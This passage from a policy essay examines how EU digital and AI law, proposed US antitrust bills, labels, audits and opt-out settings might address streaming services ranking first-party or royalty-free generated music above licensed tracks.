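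The Act doesn't say how to determine which criteria matter most. In the first section's example, the margin made up about 15 per cent of the first-party track's score and 5 per cent of the licensed track's. A company could therefore call it a minor factor, even though the licensed track would have come first without it.

A better test is to remove the margin from the formula and count how many recommendations change. Suppose 2 per cent change across the whole service but 40 per cent change on sleep playlists. The company could then reasonably omit margins from a general description of its recommender, but not from an explanation of how it chooses sleep music. No court or regulator seems to have decided the point.

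If margins influence the ranking only through staff targets or the choice of which experiments to adopt, the ranking formula contains no parameter for margins. The company could then truthfully list plays, skips and saves, and still leave listeners with the wrong impression that margins don't affect their recommendations.

An older EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses also requires them to explain their rankings. Frontier Economics' *Preferential treatment in ranking* describes two layers of rules, one requiring transparency from all platforms and the other banning self-preferencing by only the largest. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the older regulation protects business users, whereas Article 27 mainly protects consumers. The older regulation probably doesn't help record labels on Spotify, because it uses the same definition of online intermediation that keeps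 Spotify outside the Digital Markets Act. The Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025.

### Turning off profiling doesn't turn off the margin

Some duties apply only to very large online platforms and search engines, which are those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. The imaginary service has 60 million users, but it might fall below the threshold if only users of its podcasts and public playlists count. The Commission does not appear to have designated Spotify or Netflix.

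Article 38 requires these companies to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* gives the wording). Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to predict characteristics such as a person's tastes. The rule protects privacy but does little about recommendation bias, because a track's margin is the same for every listener and a platform can favour high-margin tracks without profiling anyone. For example, a sleep playlist that plays the same generated tracks to everyone would comply.

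Turning off profiling can make the bias worse. For example, half of listeners might strongly prefer the licensed track and half might prefer the first-party one, with the same averages and margins as before.

| | Licensed track | First-party track | Track that ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| With profiling, first half of listeners | 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.83 | 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56 | Licensed |
| With profiling, second half | 0.40 + 0.03 = 0.43 | 0.66 + 0.10 = 0.76 | First-party |
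| Without profiling, everyone | 0.60 + 0.03 = 0.63 | 0.56 + 0.10 = 0.66 | First-party |

When the service profiles users, it recommends to each half of the users the track they prefer, regardless of margin. If it doesn't profile them, it can rank the tracks only by average scores, which are so close that the margin determines the order.

Very large platforms must also assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's mental wellbeing. Platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute to each risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it, such as changing the ranking.

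A recommender that kept teenagers awake would clearly belong in such an assessment, but it is less clear whether replacing a pianist with a cheaper, invented one would. A regulator could try to argue that it does, because the fundamental rights on the list include a high level of consumer protection and the pluralism of the media. But a slightly worse sleep playlist does only a small harm to each listener, and the musicians' lost income isn't on the list.

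### Marks that software can read and listeners can't

The AI Act applies to the imaginary service more directly. Article 50 requires the provider of a generative system to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that this requirement covers songs and instrumental music. A company that builds a system for its own use under its own name counts as a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

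These duties took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The rule therefore now applies to both. The same amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

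A listener may never notice the mark, which can be a watermark in the sound or a line in the file's metadata. The provider must make available a tool that reads the mark and gives an understandable answer. The Commission interprets the duty to inform people at first exposure as applying when someone decides to check, which a person falling asleep to a playlist will rarely do. The marking rule also doesn't apply to the choice of tracks, because the guidelines exclude playlists and recommenders that only select or rank existing content.

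The Act requires visible or audible labels on deep fakes, which it defines as generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include realistic people who could plausibly exist. A photorealistic portrait of an invented pianist would therefore probably need a label if listeners would take the pianist for a real person. A lullaby in a singer's cloned voice would also need one, but a soft electronic hum would not. A generated piano recording is a harder case, because listeners might assume that somebody played it.

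For evidently artistic works, including music, the label must not spoil the work. A spoken warning before every lullaby would spoil it, but a clear line beside the title probably wouldn't. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code that sets out practical steps for companies that want to show they comply.

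The service could avoid most of these Article 50 duties, and keep much of the saving, by buying the tracks under an arrangement like Spotify's commissioned mood music. The supplier that ran the model would then be responsible for any labels. The guidelines only encourage a platform that distributes other people's AI content to preserve marks and help users recognise it.

Consumer law may fill some of the gap. A separate directive, cited in the guidelines, prohibits misleading omissions about a service's main characteristics. If the imaginary service advertised its playlists as the work of leading pianists, it could breach consumer law whatever the AI Act required.

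### Separating production from recommendation

A stricter law could bar companies that recommend content from owning any, so that they would have no first-party tracks to favour. Such a ban would not have affected Spotify's mood-music programme, because outside production companies supplied the tracks. It would have ended Netflix's originals and Amazon's brands, although Farronato and colleagues estimate that shoppers would be worse off without Amazon's brands.

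A milder rule would let the company own content but hide margins from the people who rank it. Under this rule, Spotify would have had to remove the PFC column from its editors' dashboard. The rule would also have to cover whoever approves experiments, or margins would still influence which software changes are approved. Outsiders would struggle to check that nobody was sharing the figures, and there seems to be no published test of such a barrier at a streaming service.

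Congress has considered both separation and a ban on self-preferencing. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a House bill from 2021, would have stopped the largest platforms from owning businesses that gave them a reason to favour their own products. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley introduced the same year, would have let them keep those businesses but forbidden them to favour their own products in ways that materially harmed competition. That standard is harder for regulators to meet than Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which doesn't require the Commission to prove harm.

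The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the second bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2023, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Neither bill appears to have become law since. Both targeted companies with sales or a market value of at least $550 billion, far above Spotify's, so they wouldn't have stopped the sleep playlists either.

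### Labels, audits and switches

A service could instead put a short note beside each track that it owns or plays at a discounted royalty. This might help because, in the royalty-gap model, the platform steers less when listeners notice the bias and can respond to it.

People listen to sleep playlists with their eyes shut, so they may not see a label. Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, criticise the EU for relying on transparency to address distorted competition, and the same criticism applies to labels. A note about royalties may also mean little to someone who wants quiet piano music. The evidence is indirect. Most people in Deezer's survey wanted labels on AI music, but the survey didn't ask about royalties. Amazon already puts a badge on its own brands, and many shoppers still buy them, so a label needn't drive people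 away from content they like.

Auditors with access to rankings and costs could measure the effect of margins without relying on listeners to notice anything. They could rerun a sample of past sessions with every track's margin set to the same value. If first-party tracks filled 30 per cent of the original playlists and 18 per cent of the rerun ones, margins would account for the 12-point difference.

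They could also look for bias that does not appear as a term in the formula. Suppose that over five years a service tested 100 changes that made no measurable difference to listening. Half of the changes raised its margin, and it adopted 40 of the 100. If margins played no part in its decisions, about 20 of the 40 should have raised the margin. The chance of 32 or more doing so would be less than 1 in 10,000.

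Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give auditors all relevant data. But the auditors check compliance with the Digital Services Act, which doesn't forbid ranking by margin, so a recommender that ranks by margin could pass. Vetted researchers can also request data, and according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, their work should be useful to auditors. But their requests must concern systemic risks, and a platform can ask for a request to be changed if the data would reveal trade secrets, which royalty contracts usually contain.

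The law firm Freshfields objects on more technical grounds that the documentation of machine-learning systems is often hard to understand in isolation, which is a good reason to let auditors run the recommender as well as read about it. Acting on their findings would still require a rule, such as a limit on how much margins may change a ranking. Even so, audits look like the most promising of these remedies, because they would detect favouring of discounted third-party music as well as first-party tracks. The best evidence about Spotify's programme came from internal messages, which suggests that inside access matters. However, no published audit seems to have tested whether royalty costs influence a streaming service's recommendations.

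The last remedy is a setting that excludes generated content, which Deezer already offers. The marks that the AI Act requires should make such a setting easier to build. It would respect differences in taste but filter tracks by how they were made rather than by what the platform pays for them. It would therefore keep mood music by human pianists that costs the platform little and remove a generated track that earned its creator the full royalty.

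Few people use such controls, so the default matters a great deal. If royalty-free generated tracks made up 10 per cent of listening, they would save Spotify up to €320 million a quarter at its 2026 revenue. That saving would fall to €304 million if 5 per cent of listeners turned the tracks off, and to €16 million if the tracks were off by default and 5 per cent turned them on.
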